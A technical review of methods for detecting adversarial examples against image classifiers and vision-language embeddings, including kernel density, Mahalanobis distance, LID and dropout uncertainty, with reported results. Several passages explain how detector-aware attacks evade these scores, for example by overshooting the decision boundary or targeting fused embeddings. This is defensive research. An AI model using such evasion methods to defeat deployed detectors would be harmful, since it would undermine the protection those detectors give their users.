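An attacker can change an image's label without changing the last principal components of its pixels, but not without changing the output of the classifier's last hidden layer. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called activations or features, from the output of the layer before. The label depends on the image $x$ only through the features of the last hidden layer, written $\phi(x)$. If an adversarial example $x'$ gets a different label from its original $x$, then $\phi(x') \ne \phi(x)$. A detector that uses these features therefore always has some change to look for, although the new features may not be unusual.

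Distances between features also tend to be more informative than distances between pixels. Shifting a photograph of a truck by two pixels can change thousands of pixel values, but a good classifier gives both versions similar features. Feinman and colleagues expected the curved manifold of natural images to be flatter and simpler in the deeper layers, which would make it easier to measure how far an image lies from a class.

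The classifier's own confidence is a simpler but unreliable signal. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that a network can be highly confident about an abnormal input that lies far from the decision boundary. They therefore measured abnormality in the features, before the network reduces them to class probabilities.

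### Li and Li's cascade

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, first applied PCA to a later layer of VGG, an older convolutional network, using 50,000 ImageNet images and 4,000 adversarial examples from the L-BFGS attack. The adversarial examples varied less than benign images along the first 500 to 700 components and more along the last 1,000 to 1,500, where some were five to ten standard deviations from the average.

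A classifier that used only these tail components was more than 99% accurate. Li and Li abandoned it because the tail contributes almost nothing to the network's decision, so an attacker who knew of the defence could remove the traces. Pixel-space PCA has the same weakness.

Their next detector used the convolutional layers, where a single image provides many measurements. Each filter in such a layer looks for one small pattern and records how strongly it appears at every position in the image. A layer with $K$ filters therefore produces $K$ numbers at each position. The detector handles each layer in three steps:

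1. It fits PCA to these $K$-number vectors from benign images and whitens the coefficients.
2. For a new image, it averages the absolute size of each whitened coefficient over all positions. It also records the minimum, maximum and quartiles of the features.
3. A linear classifier, trained on both benign images and adversarial examples, uses these statistics to judge the image.

Classifiers that each used a single layer of VGG-16 had accuracies between 71% and 84%. To improve accuracy, Li and Li arranged the classifiers in a cascade, with one stage per layer. If a stage classifies an image as benign, the image leaves the cascade. Otherwise it goes on to the next stage. The detector flags an image only if no stage classifies it as benign.

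The cascade was 90.7% accurate on VGG-16. On AlexNet, a smaller network, its accuracy was 83.4% and its AUROC was 90.7%. Both tests used L-BFGS, the same attack that generated the training examples.

### How errors build up over the stages

Li and Li reported that the first stage, which uses the first convolutional layer, cleared more than 80% of benign images with 100% precision, meaning that none of the cleared images were adversarial. If adversarial examples are the positives, this is a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of just under 20%. Carlini and Wagner later described the result as an 80% true positive rate at a 0% false positive rate, which holds only if benign images are the positives.

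Carlini and Wagner tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using their own, stronger attack for both the training and the test examples. The first stage did much worse:

| First stage of the cascade | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Li: ImageNet, L-BFGS | 100% | under 20% |
| Carlini and Wagner: MNIST | 62% | 37% |
| Carlini and Wagner: CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% |

A detector that guessed at random would have equal rates, and the CIFAR-10 result isn't far from that. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, because the datasets differ too. Still, Li and Li had hoped that their statistics would resist attackers because the statistics are unsuited to gradient-based search, and Carlini and Wagner's attack didn't need to search against the detector because it didn't take the detector into account.

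How the errors build up depends on the rule that combines the stages. Let $f_i$ and $t_i$ be the false and true positive rates of stage $i$, counting only the images that reach it. Under Li and Li's rule, the detector flags an image only if every stage finds it suspicious, so the overall rates are

$$F = \prod_i f_i, \qquad T = \prod_i t_i.$$

Each stage reduces false alarms but also lets some attacks through. On AlexNet, Li and Li set each threshold to keep 97% of the adversarial examples, which leaves $0.97^5$, or 86%, of them after five stages.

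Carlini and Wagner described a different rule, under which the cascade accepts an image only if every stage accepts it. A benign image then has to pass all the tests. If the stages err independently, the overall false positive rate is

$$F = 1 - \prod_i (1-f_i).$$

Even with a false positive rate of 1% per stage, five stages would together flag 4.9% of benign images. At a rate of 37% per stage, they would flag 90%. Carlini and Wagner reported overall false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

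Li and Li's original rule would avoid these false alarms but miss most attacks. Five independent stages with the MNIST rates would flag 0.7% of benign images and catch 9% of attacks.

### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Kernel density estimation measures how crowded the region around a point is. Feinman and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer, as one half of a detector that also used Bayesian uncertainty. If the classifier assigns an image to class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class, the estimated density is

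$$\hat K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

up to a constant factor. A low density is suspicious, so the detection score is $-\log \hat K(x)$. The comparison is with the class that the classifier chose, right or wrong. A panda that the network labels a gibbon should have features unlike those of real gibbons.

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far each training image's influence reaches. A training image at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.37 to the sum, one at $2\sigma$ 0.018, and one at $3\sigma$ about 0.0001. If $\sigma$ is too small, the estimate consists of narrow spikes around the training images, and new benign images fall into the gaps. If $\sigma$ is too large, the estimate is so smooth that it hardly distinguishes typical images from unusual ones. Feinman and colleagues noted that one can choose the value that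 makes the training data most likely, and that a larger training set allows a smaller bandwidth.

The two extremes also show what the score measures. With a very small bandwidth, the nearest training image dominates the sum, so the score depends on the distance to that one image. With a very large bandwidth, $\exp(-u)$ is close to $1-u$, which gives

$$\hat K(x) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\mu_t\rVert^2 + v_t}{\sigma^2},$$

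where $\mu_t$ is the average feature vector of the class and $v_t$ is the average squared distance of its training images from $\mu_t$. Only the distance to the class average then matters. Between these extremes, the score depends on the local shape of the class.

### Why the density score fails on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner compared the density of each CIFAR-10 test image with that of the closest adversarial example they could find. In 80% of the pairs, the adversarial example had the higher density, so by this measure it looked more normal than the original.

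No threshold can fix this, because in those 80% of pairs any threshold that flags the adversarial example also flags its original. The detector can flag the adversarial example and accept the original in at most 20% of pairs, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 20 percentage points. Its AUROC is therefore at most 68%, and at a 1% false positive rate it catches at most 21% of the attacks. Reversing the rule to flag high densities would reject the benign images that are most typical of their class.

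An experiment by Feinman and colleagues suggests how the density can rise. They ran BIM on a few MNIST digits and computed the density after each step. The density under the true class fell while the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed. A classifier picks a class because the image's features resemble that class's features, so an attack that strengthens the wrong answer can also move the image towards that class's training images. If the original was an unusual member of its own class, the adversarial example can have a higher density than the original without moving very close to the new class.

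However, Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples had a lower density than their originals. They used the version of the attack that changes few pixels, against a 12-layer network with 82.6% accuracy, and the average $L_2$ size of the changes was 2.70. Carlini and Wagner used the version that minimises the $L_2$ size, against a network with 91.5% accuracy, and needed an average of only 0.169. The size of the perturbation may explain the conflict, as it may for the PCA detector, but neither team varied one factor at a time. The worse result matters more to a defender, because an attacker can choose the version of the attack that works.

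The score does better on MNIST, where it detected Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack. To evade it, they searched for adversarial digits with a higher density than half of the training images. The search succeeded, but the average $L_2$ size of the changes rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice them. An attacker who had only 5% of the training images, none of which the detector used, also succeeded with changes of the same size.

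### Mahalanobis distance and whitening

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from an average, in units that take account of how much the data vary in each direction. With average feature vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its square is

$$M^2(x) = (\phi(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu).$$

PCA on the features gives $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances, so $\Sigma^{-1} = U\Lambda^{-1}U^\top$. With $c_i$ and $z_i$ defined as for pixels,

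$$M^2(x) = \sum_i \frac{c_i^2}{\lambda_i} = \sum_i z_i^2.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore the sum of the squared whitened PCA coefficients. The squared Euclidean distance adds up the $c_i^2$ without dividing by the variances.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's tail variance is nearly the squared Mahalanobis distance, restricted to the last pixel components and averaged. Mahalanobis distance also includes the leading components, so it responds to changes that a tail score ignores. But a change confined to a few components can be small compared with the normal variation in the sum. With 512 independent, normally distributed features, the squared distance averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32. Moving an image by three standard deviations along one component adds only about 9, while moving it by one standard deviation along every component adds about 512.

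### One average per class

A single average is a poor description of features that form a separate cluster for each class. Lee and colleagues gave each class $c$ its own average $\mu_c$, kept one covariance matrix for all classes, and measured the distance to the nearest class:

$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures the spread of training images around their own class averages. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that sharing one matrix across classes avoids numerical problems, because there are usually too few examples per class to estimate separate ones. CIFAR-100, for example, has 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix of 512 features estimated from 500 images has no inverse, so the distance would be undefined.

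Lee and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for this model. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance matrix, the log-probability of the features under class $c$ is, up to a constant, minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to $\mu_c$. This distance contains the term $\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$, which is the same for every class and so cancels in comparisons between classes. The remaining terms are linear in the features, like the final layer of an ordinary classifier.

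The cancelled term helps explain why confidence is a poor detector. The term grows as the features move away from the normal range, and Mahalanobis distance includes it, but the class probabilities don't depend on it. This argument doesn't prove that real features follow bell curves, and Lee and colleagues said only that they might. As evidence, they showed that assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

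The complete detector computes the distance at several layers, after averaging each filter's output over all positions. It also shifts each input slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which can further separate normal and abnormal inputs. A logistic regression then weights the layers. It learns the weights from adversarial examples, so the detector is supervised.

Lee and colleagues compared it with two rivals. One combined kernel density with the classifier's confidence. The other was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses the distances $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

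$$\text{LID}(x) = \left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

If data fill a $d$-dimensional region evenly, LID is roughly $d$. A point far from all the data has neighbours at nearly equal distances, which makes the logarithms close to zero and LID large.

These were the AUROCs for a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM only |
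|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 82.3% | 96.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.1% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 55.9% | 82.2% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

Mahalanobis distance was a clear advance in 2018, especially on the Carlini-Wagner attack. It also transferred fairly well from FGSM to unseen attacks, except DeepFool. The density detector transferred badly. When trained on FGSM, it had an AUROC of 16.2% on BIM, far below chance, which means it usually rated clean inputs as more likely to be adversarial than BIM examples. All four attacks targeted the classifier and did not try to evade the detectors.

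### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use these scores as baselines for new methods, and the results vary widely even against attackers who ignore the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested LID on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. On CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC ranged from 67.9% to 92.7% depending on the attack.

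Mahalanobis distance can also fail because a network's features do not separate clean images from adversarial ones. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) found almost no difference between the two kinds of image in their Mahalanobis scores on two MNIST-like datasets, one of clothing and one of handwritten Japanese characters. In medical imaging, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with a method based on random noise, using two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Mahalanobis distance was less accurate on all three networks and raised more false alarms.

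*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tested a more elaborate version of the Mahalanobis approach, but it did worse than the standard one on CIFAR-100 against the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, probably because the estimate of its larger covariance matrix was unstable.

The best recent results come from models trained on images and captions together. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested four scores on the embeddings of such models, the vectors that represent images: kernel density, Mahalanobis distance, LID, and the average distance to the $k$ nearest benign images (k-NN). On a version of CLIP built on a ResNet, every score had an AUROC above 96% on all five classification datasets. More of the length of adversarial embeddings lay in the directions along which benign embeddings vary least, much as Li and Li had found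 in VGG.

The type of attack probably contributed to these results, because the attacks targeted the embedding itself rather than the score of one wrong class. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the attacker tries to maximise $(z'-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z'-z)$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings before and after the attack. This is the squared Mahalanobis length of the change, so the attacker makes the change as easy as possible for a Mahalanobis detector to spot. The theorem that adversarial embeddings lie further from benign ones also assumes that adversarial embeddings are more than three times as far from the manifold as benign embeddings can be.

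Results were much worse when the attack targeted a part of the model that most of the detectors did not use. ALBEF, another model in the study, combines the image and text vectors into a fused embedding. An attack on the fused embedding can succeed without moving the image embedding very far. Three of the four scores used only the image embedding, while LID used both. The middle column below gives the AUROCs for this attack on ImageNet. The last column, from *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, gives the average over three attacks on a vision-transformer version of CLIP with CIFAR-10 images. Each of those attacks also took the detector into account.

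| Score | CLIP, attack on image embedding (ImageNet) | ALBEF, attack on fused embedding (ImageNet) | CLIP, detector-aware attacks (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 99.7% | 51.9% | 69.2% |
| Kernel density | 98.7% | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.6% | 81.4% | 69.3% |
| LID | 99.3% | 78.8% | 65.6% |

Against the detector-aware attacks, the four scores were within four percentage points of one another. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, they ranged from 64.8% to 75.2%. The paper's own detector, which combines 43 features of the image's similarity to a set of text prompts, did better, at 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10. It was also slower, taking 29 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor, compared with 6 for Mahalanobis distance.

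Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran detector-aware attacks on models that match images with captions. These attacks lowered the AUROC of k-NN on CLIP with a vision transformer from 100% to 61.2% on one dataset. Across all the models and datasets, k-NN's AUROC against these attacks was between 49.8% and 74.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as robust.

LID kept higher scores in most of the tests, although its AUROC fell to 31.6% in one. Some of its high scores are doubtful. When the attack targeted the fused embedding, LID detected the detector-aware version better than the ordinary one in all four comparisons, with an AUROC of 89.8% against 74.3% in one case. An attacker who knows the detector could still use the ordinary attack, so knowing the detector should never make an attack easier to detect. The two tests used different batch sizes, which may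 explain part of the gap, but the detector-aware attack was probably also weaker than it could have been.

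## How Bayesian uncertainty becomes a detection score

The distance and density scores measure where an image's features lie in a single fixed network. A Bayesian score measures whether other networks that fit the training data about equally well would give the image the same label. These networks should agree on images like those in the training set, because the training data constrain their predictions there, but they may disagree on images further away. If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, this disagreement should reveal them.

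### A posterior over network weights

Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights, written $\omega$. A Bayesian neural network instead assigns a probability to every possible setting. After training data $D$, this distribution is the posterior:

$$p(\omega \mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid\omega)\,p(\omega)}{p(D)}.$$

The prior $p(\omega)$ usually favours small weights, and $p(D\mid\omega)$ is high for weights that predict the training labels well. To classify an image, the Bayesian network averages the predictions of all settings in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice it uses $T$ random draws $\omega_1,\ldots,\omega_T$:

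$$p(y\mid x,D) = \int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,\omega_t).$$

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a realistic network. The most faithful sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is limited in practice to models with a few hundred thousand weights, according to *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024). Larger networks need an approximation such as variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

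Monte Carlo dropout is a version that needs particularly little computation. Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting by switching off random units at each training step. Normally, all units are on when the network classifies new images. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that training with dropout amounts to a form of variational inference, so a user can leave dropout on and treat each pass as a draw from an approximate posterior. If $M_l$ is the trained weight matrix of layer $l$, each pass uses $M_l\,\mathrm{diag}(z_l)$, where the entries of $z_l$ are randomly 0 or 1. A network that already has dropout needs no retraining, but it must run $T$ passes instead of one.

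The approximation is crude because each draw is the same trained network with some units randomly switched off, often only in the last few layers.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

A network's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a badly written digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights, which more data could fix. A detector needs the epistemic kind, because a digit can be ambiguous without being an attack.

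Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared the formulas that researchers had used. Let $p_{tj}$ be the probability that pass $t$ gives to class $j$, out of $C$ classes, and let $\hat p_j$ be its average over the passes. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction:

$$H(\hat p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{C}\hat p_j\log\hat p_j.$$

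The expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the separate passes, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the weights:

$$I = H(\hat p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t).$$

Mutual information measures how much we would learn about the weights from the true label. It is zero when every pass gives the same prediction, even if that prediction is uncertain.

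The simplest measure is the softmax variance, named after the function that turns a network's class scores into probabilities:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_{tj}-\hat p_j)^2.$$

It looks ad hoc, but Smith and Gal showed that it approximates the mutual information. Written out in full,

$$I = \sum_j\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tj}\log p_{tj} - \hat p_j\log\hat p_j\right).$$

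The first term in the series for $\log p$ around 1 is $p-1$, which turns $p\log p$ into $p^2-p$. The terms without squares cancel, because $\hat p_j$ is the average of the $p_{tj}$, leaving

$$I \approx \sum_j\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tj}^2 - \hat p_j^2\right) = C\sigma^2.$$

The approximation is rough for classes with small average probabilities. If we instead expand around $\hat p_j$, we divide each class's variance by $2\hat p_j$, so mutual information gives more weight to disagreement about unlikely classes.

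### A two-class example

Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs, and the user runs it many times on one image. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Probability of "dog" in each pass | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the passes 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| All passes 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
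| All passes 0.99, but the image shows a cat | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each pass gives a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions conflict. In the middle row, every pass gives a probability near 0.5. Predictive entropy is the same in both rows because the average prediction is 0.5 in both, but mutual information and variance differ. In the top row, $C\sigma^2$ is 0.32, reasonably close to the exact mutual information of 0.368.

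The bottom row is the dangerous case because no threshold on any of the measures would catch the error. All the passes make the same mistake, and every measure is as low as it would be for an easy photograph of a dog.

An attacker's input can end up in the bottom row even if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Entropy is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed the predictive entropy. If the average probability of "dog" is 0.99, the mutual information is at most 0.056, whatever the separate passes predict. Smith and Gal pointed out that attacks which maximise the probability of a wrong class therefore also tend to reduce the uncertainty.

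### Feinman and colleagues' experiment

Feinman and colleagues used dropout uncertainty alongside kernel density to catch adversarial examples that density would miss near a decision boundary. They ran each image through the network 50 times, randomly switching off half the units in the dropout layers each time, and measured the variance of the outputs.

Their benign images included noisy ones, so a detector that merely flagged altered images would have done badly on this test. For FGSM and BIM, they added random noise with the same average $L_2$ size as the attack. For JSMA and the few-pixel version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, they set as many random pixels to black or white as the attack had changed.

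They ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued for a fixed number of steps, well beyond the decision boundary. The table shows how often the adversarial example had higher uncertainty than its original, followed by the AUROC of the detector that combined uncertainty and density.

| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SVHN |
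|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 90.6% | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 97.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| BIM, continued past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 82.1% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% | 97.9% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| All attacks | – | – | 92.6% | 85.5% | 90.2% |

These were good results for 2017, especially since the comparison included noisy images. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found much the same effect with four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST. Predictive entropy, mutual information and the share of passes that disagreed with the majority label all rose under FGSM. But all three also rose under Gaussian noise, and FGSM on MNIST is about the easiest test available.

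### An attack that lowers uncertainty

In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of the images when BIM continued past the boundary (see the table). A threshold on uncertainty alone could therefore have flagged at most four percentage points more of these adversarial examples than of their originals. The combined detector still reached 95.4%, because the density score fell for 98.8% of the images.

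The cause is the way softmax turns scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability depends only on the margin, the difference between the two class scores. Suppose dropout raises the margin by 2 in half the passes and lowers it by 2 in the others. At the decision boundary, where the margin averages 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and their variance is 0.145. If the attack continues until the average margin is 6, the probabilities are 0.9997 and 0.982, and the variance is 0.00008. The margin still varies as much as before, but the variance of the probabilities is nearly 2,000 times smaller.

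So softmax variance, like the (k,p) point and PERT, largely measures how close an image is to a decision boundary, and a larger perturbation can evade it in the same way.

An experiment on brain signals suggests that two attacks can even move the score in opposite directions. Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, trained detectors for networks that interpret electrical recordings from the scalp. On one dataset, dropout uncertainty detected PGD with an AUROC between 94.0% and 99.8%, depending on the network. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the results depended heavily on which attack had supplied the training examples:

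| Network | Trained on Carlini-Wagner | Trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 70.4% | 30.8% |
| DeepCNN | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| ShallowCNN | 74.9% | 25.2% |

The two figures in each row add up to about 100%, which happens when a detector with a single score learns the opposite rule, flagging low values instead of high ones or the reverse. One attack must have raised the uncertainty and the other lowered it. Chen and Wu didn't report which, but the FGSM perturbations were about ten times as long as the Carlini-Wagner ones, so FGSM probably pushed the signals well past the boundary. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't tell whether to flag uncertainty above or below the benign range.

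### Smith and Gal's maps of uncertainty

Smith and Gal first tested whether mutual information separates unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. They blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two faint digits on top of each other, which is unlike anything in the training data. Averaging in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and rebuilds them, gives a plausible digit of uncertain identity. Across 3,000 halfway blends, mutual information was high for the pixel averages and low for the latent-space averages, while predictive entropy did not separate the two kinds.

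This is good evidence that mutual information responds to unfamiliar images on MNIST, but it could still miss some, so Smith and Gal looked for images it misses. They trained an autoencoder with two latent numbers so that they could draw the digits on a flat map. They then decoded each point on the map into an image and computed the dropout network's uncertainty about it.

Near the training data, the map looked reasonable. Further out, it had holes, regions where the rebuilt images were nonsense but the network still made confident predictions that varied little between passes. For example, it confidently classified one shapeless blob as a 2. An attacker could search for such holes, and Smith and Gal suggested that the holes might explain why dropout networks remain vulnerable.

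They attributed this to variational inference's tendency to underestimate uncertainty. A posterior over millions of weights probably has many separate peaks, each a different way of fitting the data. The usual measure of how close an approximation is to the posterior heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has little, but only lightly penalises missing a peak. A dropout network therefore tends to settle around one peak and leave out the networks at the others, including those that would have disagreed about the blob.

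Several dropout networks trained from different random starting points should settle around different peaks, and the user can pool the passes from this ensemble. Smith and Gal found that even a small ensemble filled some of the holes, though they showed this by comparing maps and gave no detection rates. They also noted that nothing guarantees that an ensemble represents the true posterior. It would only if the peaks were about equally likely and training reached each of them about equally often.

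### Cats and dogs

For a more realistic test, Smith and Gal used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer with a new one preceded by dropout, and ran each image through the network 20 times. Their benign images again included some with Gaussian noise. They used two perturbation budgets to test FGSM, BIM and a version of BIM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next.

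Among attacks that changed the label, mutual information had an AUROC of 72.3% to 73.3% for BIM and 66.5% to 66.9% for the momentum attack, but was at chance for FGSM. Predictive entropy did far worse on the iterative attacks, with AUROCs between 4.1% and 7.2%, because the network was nearly always more certain about the adversarial examples than about the benign images. Flagging low entropy instead of high would have caught most of these attacks, but an attacker could evade that rule by stopping nearer the decision boundary.

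The two results are consistent only if the benign images were ambiguous to the network and it made similar, uncertain predictions for them on every pass. This is because mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, and the adversarial examples had very low entropy but higher mutual information than most benign images. Such a pattern would be odd, although Smith and Gal did suspect that the dataset contained many ambiguous images. Feng and colleagues later traced the favourable findings to implementation errors.

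Smith and Gal wrote that dropout alone was not a convincing defence, and that better approximations of the posterior should make networks harder to fool. They also concluded that dropout networks were harder to attack than ordinary ones, but their table suggests the opposite. At the smaller budget, BIM changed the label of 90.0% of images with dropout on and 75.7% with it off.

### Measuring variance before the softmax

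If softmax hides the disagreement, a detector can measure it earlier in the network. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, did this with a small ensemble. LiBRe starts from a finished network and makes 20 copies of its last block of layers, while all the copies share the earlier layers. Further training then lets the copies drift apart. If copy $t$ produces the feature vector $z_t$, and $\bar z$ is the average over the copies, the detection score is

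$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t-\bar z\rVert^2.$$

LiBRe is just slightly slower than the original network because only the last block runs 20 times. The score also works for tasks without class probabilities, such as matching faces.

An ablation on ImageNet shows how much it matters where the measurement is taken. All the iterative attacks took 20 steps within a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size, so they had plenty of room to go past the decision boundary.

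| Detector and score | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, softmax variance | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, feature variance | 100% | 98.0% |
| LiBRe, softmax variance | 36.1% | 10.7% |
| LiBRe, feature variance | 99.4% | 98.5% |

These AUROCs come from the same networks and differ only in where Deng and colleagues measured the variance. They attributed the gap to softmax discarding information irrelevant to the label. The shrinking variance beyond the boundary would also produce this gap.

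Even with feature variance, dropout did not detect every attack well. Its AUROC for FGSM was only 60.7%, while LiBRe's was 100%. LiBRe's lowest AUROC over ten attacks was 98.3%, and it preserved the classifier's accuracy, at 76.2%. On three face-recognition models, its AUROC was at least 99.8% against every attack. In object detection, where the network also has to locate the objects, its AUROC was between 93.6% and 97.2%.

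Much of the improvement over other Bayesian networks comes from a training step that has little to do with Bayesian inference. During the further training, Deng and colleagues added uniform random noise to images and rewarded the copies for giving different features to the noisy images. Training a simpler Bayesian network the same way raised its AUROC for FGSM from 2.9% to 99.0%. They acknowledged that this step moves the result away from the true posterior.

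It also means LiBRe is trained to flag noise. On ImageNet, the training noise had a maximum size between 8/255 and 32/255, so a harmless photograph with similar noise should score high. Feinman and colleagues, and Smith and Gal, counted noisy images as benign. LiBRe's near-perfect figures come from an easier comparison with normal images, and its false positive rate on noisy photographs could be much higher.

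### Comparing whole layers

BATER, from Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, combines the Bayesian approach with the hidden-layer distances of the previous section. Each weight in the network follows a bell curve with its own average and width, which doubles the number of parameters. The detector works as follows:

1. It runs the image through the network several times, drawing new weights each time, and collects the outputs of selected hidden layers.
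2. For each of these layers, it compares the distribution of outputs with the distribution for training images of the predicted class. The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
3. A logistic regression, trained on benign and adversarial examples, combines the distances.

The random weights appear to be essential. Li and colleagues proved that, if the network is approximately linear in the relevant range, randomness can only increase the distance between an image's outputs before and after an attack. When they applied the same procedure to an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting PGD attacks was between 41.0% and 72.9%, depending on the class, compared with 91.5% to 99.5% with random weights.

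Unlike most papers on Bayesian detectors, this one also reports true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Data and attack | AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 99.5% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 97.1% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 98.0% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet subset, Carlini-Wagner | 94.1% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD adapted to BATER | 89.3% | 0.2% |

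The last two rows show that a detector with a high AUROC can still catch few adversarial examples at a strict threshold. On the ImageNet subset, LID's AUROC for the same attack was 90.5%, lower than BATER's, but LID caught 40.1% of the adversarial examples.

Li and colleagues had noticed that PGD made the hidden outputs spread more widely than benign images did, so they designed the adapted attack to limit this spread. They described the result on CIFAR-10 as "not bad". That description is fair for the AUROC, but at a 1% false positive rate the detector detected almost none of the adversarial images.

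Using BATER also requires knowing something about the attack in advance. On CIFAR-10, PGD left its clearest traces in the deep layers and the Carlini-Wagner attack left its clearest traces in some of the early ones, so the researchers chose the layers using adversarial examples from each attack. They detected high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples with an AUROC of at least 99.5% on CIFAR-10, but only after choosing the layers again.

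### Evidence from a single pass

Evidential deep learning does away with repeated passes. The network outputs an amount of evidence $e_i \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. With $\alpha_i = e_i+1$ and $S = \sum_i\alpha_i$, the average probability of class $i$ and the uncertainty are

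$$\bar p_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

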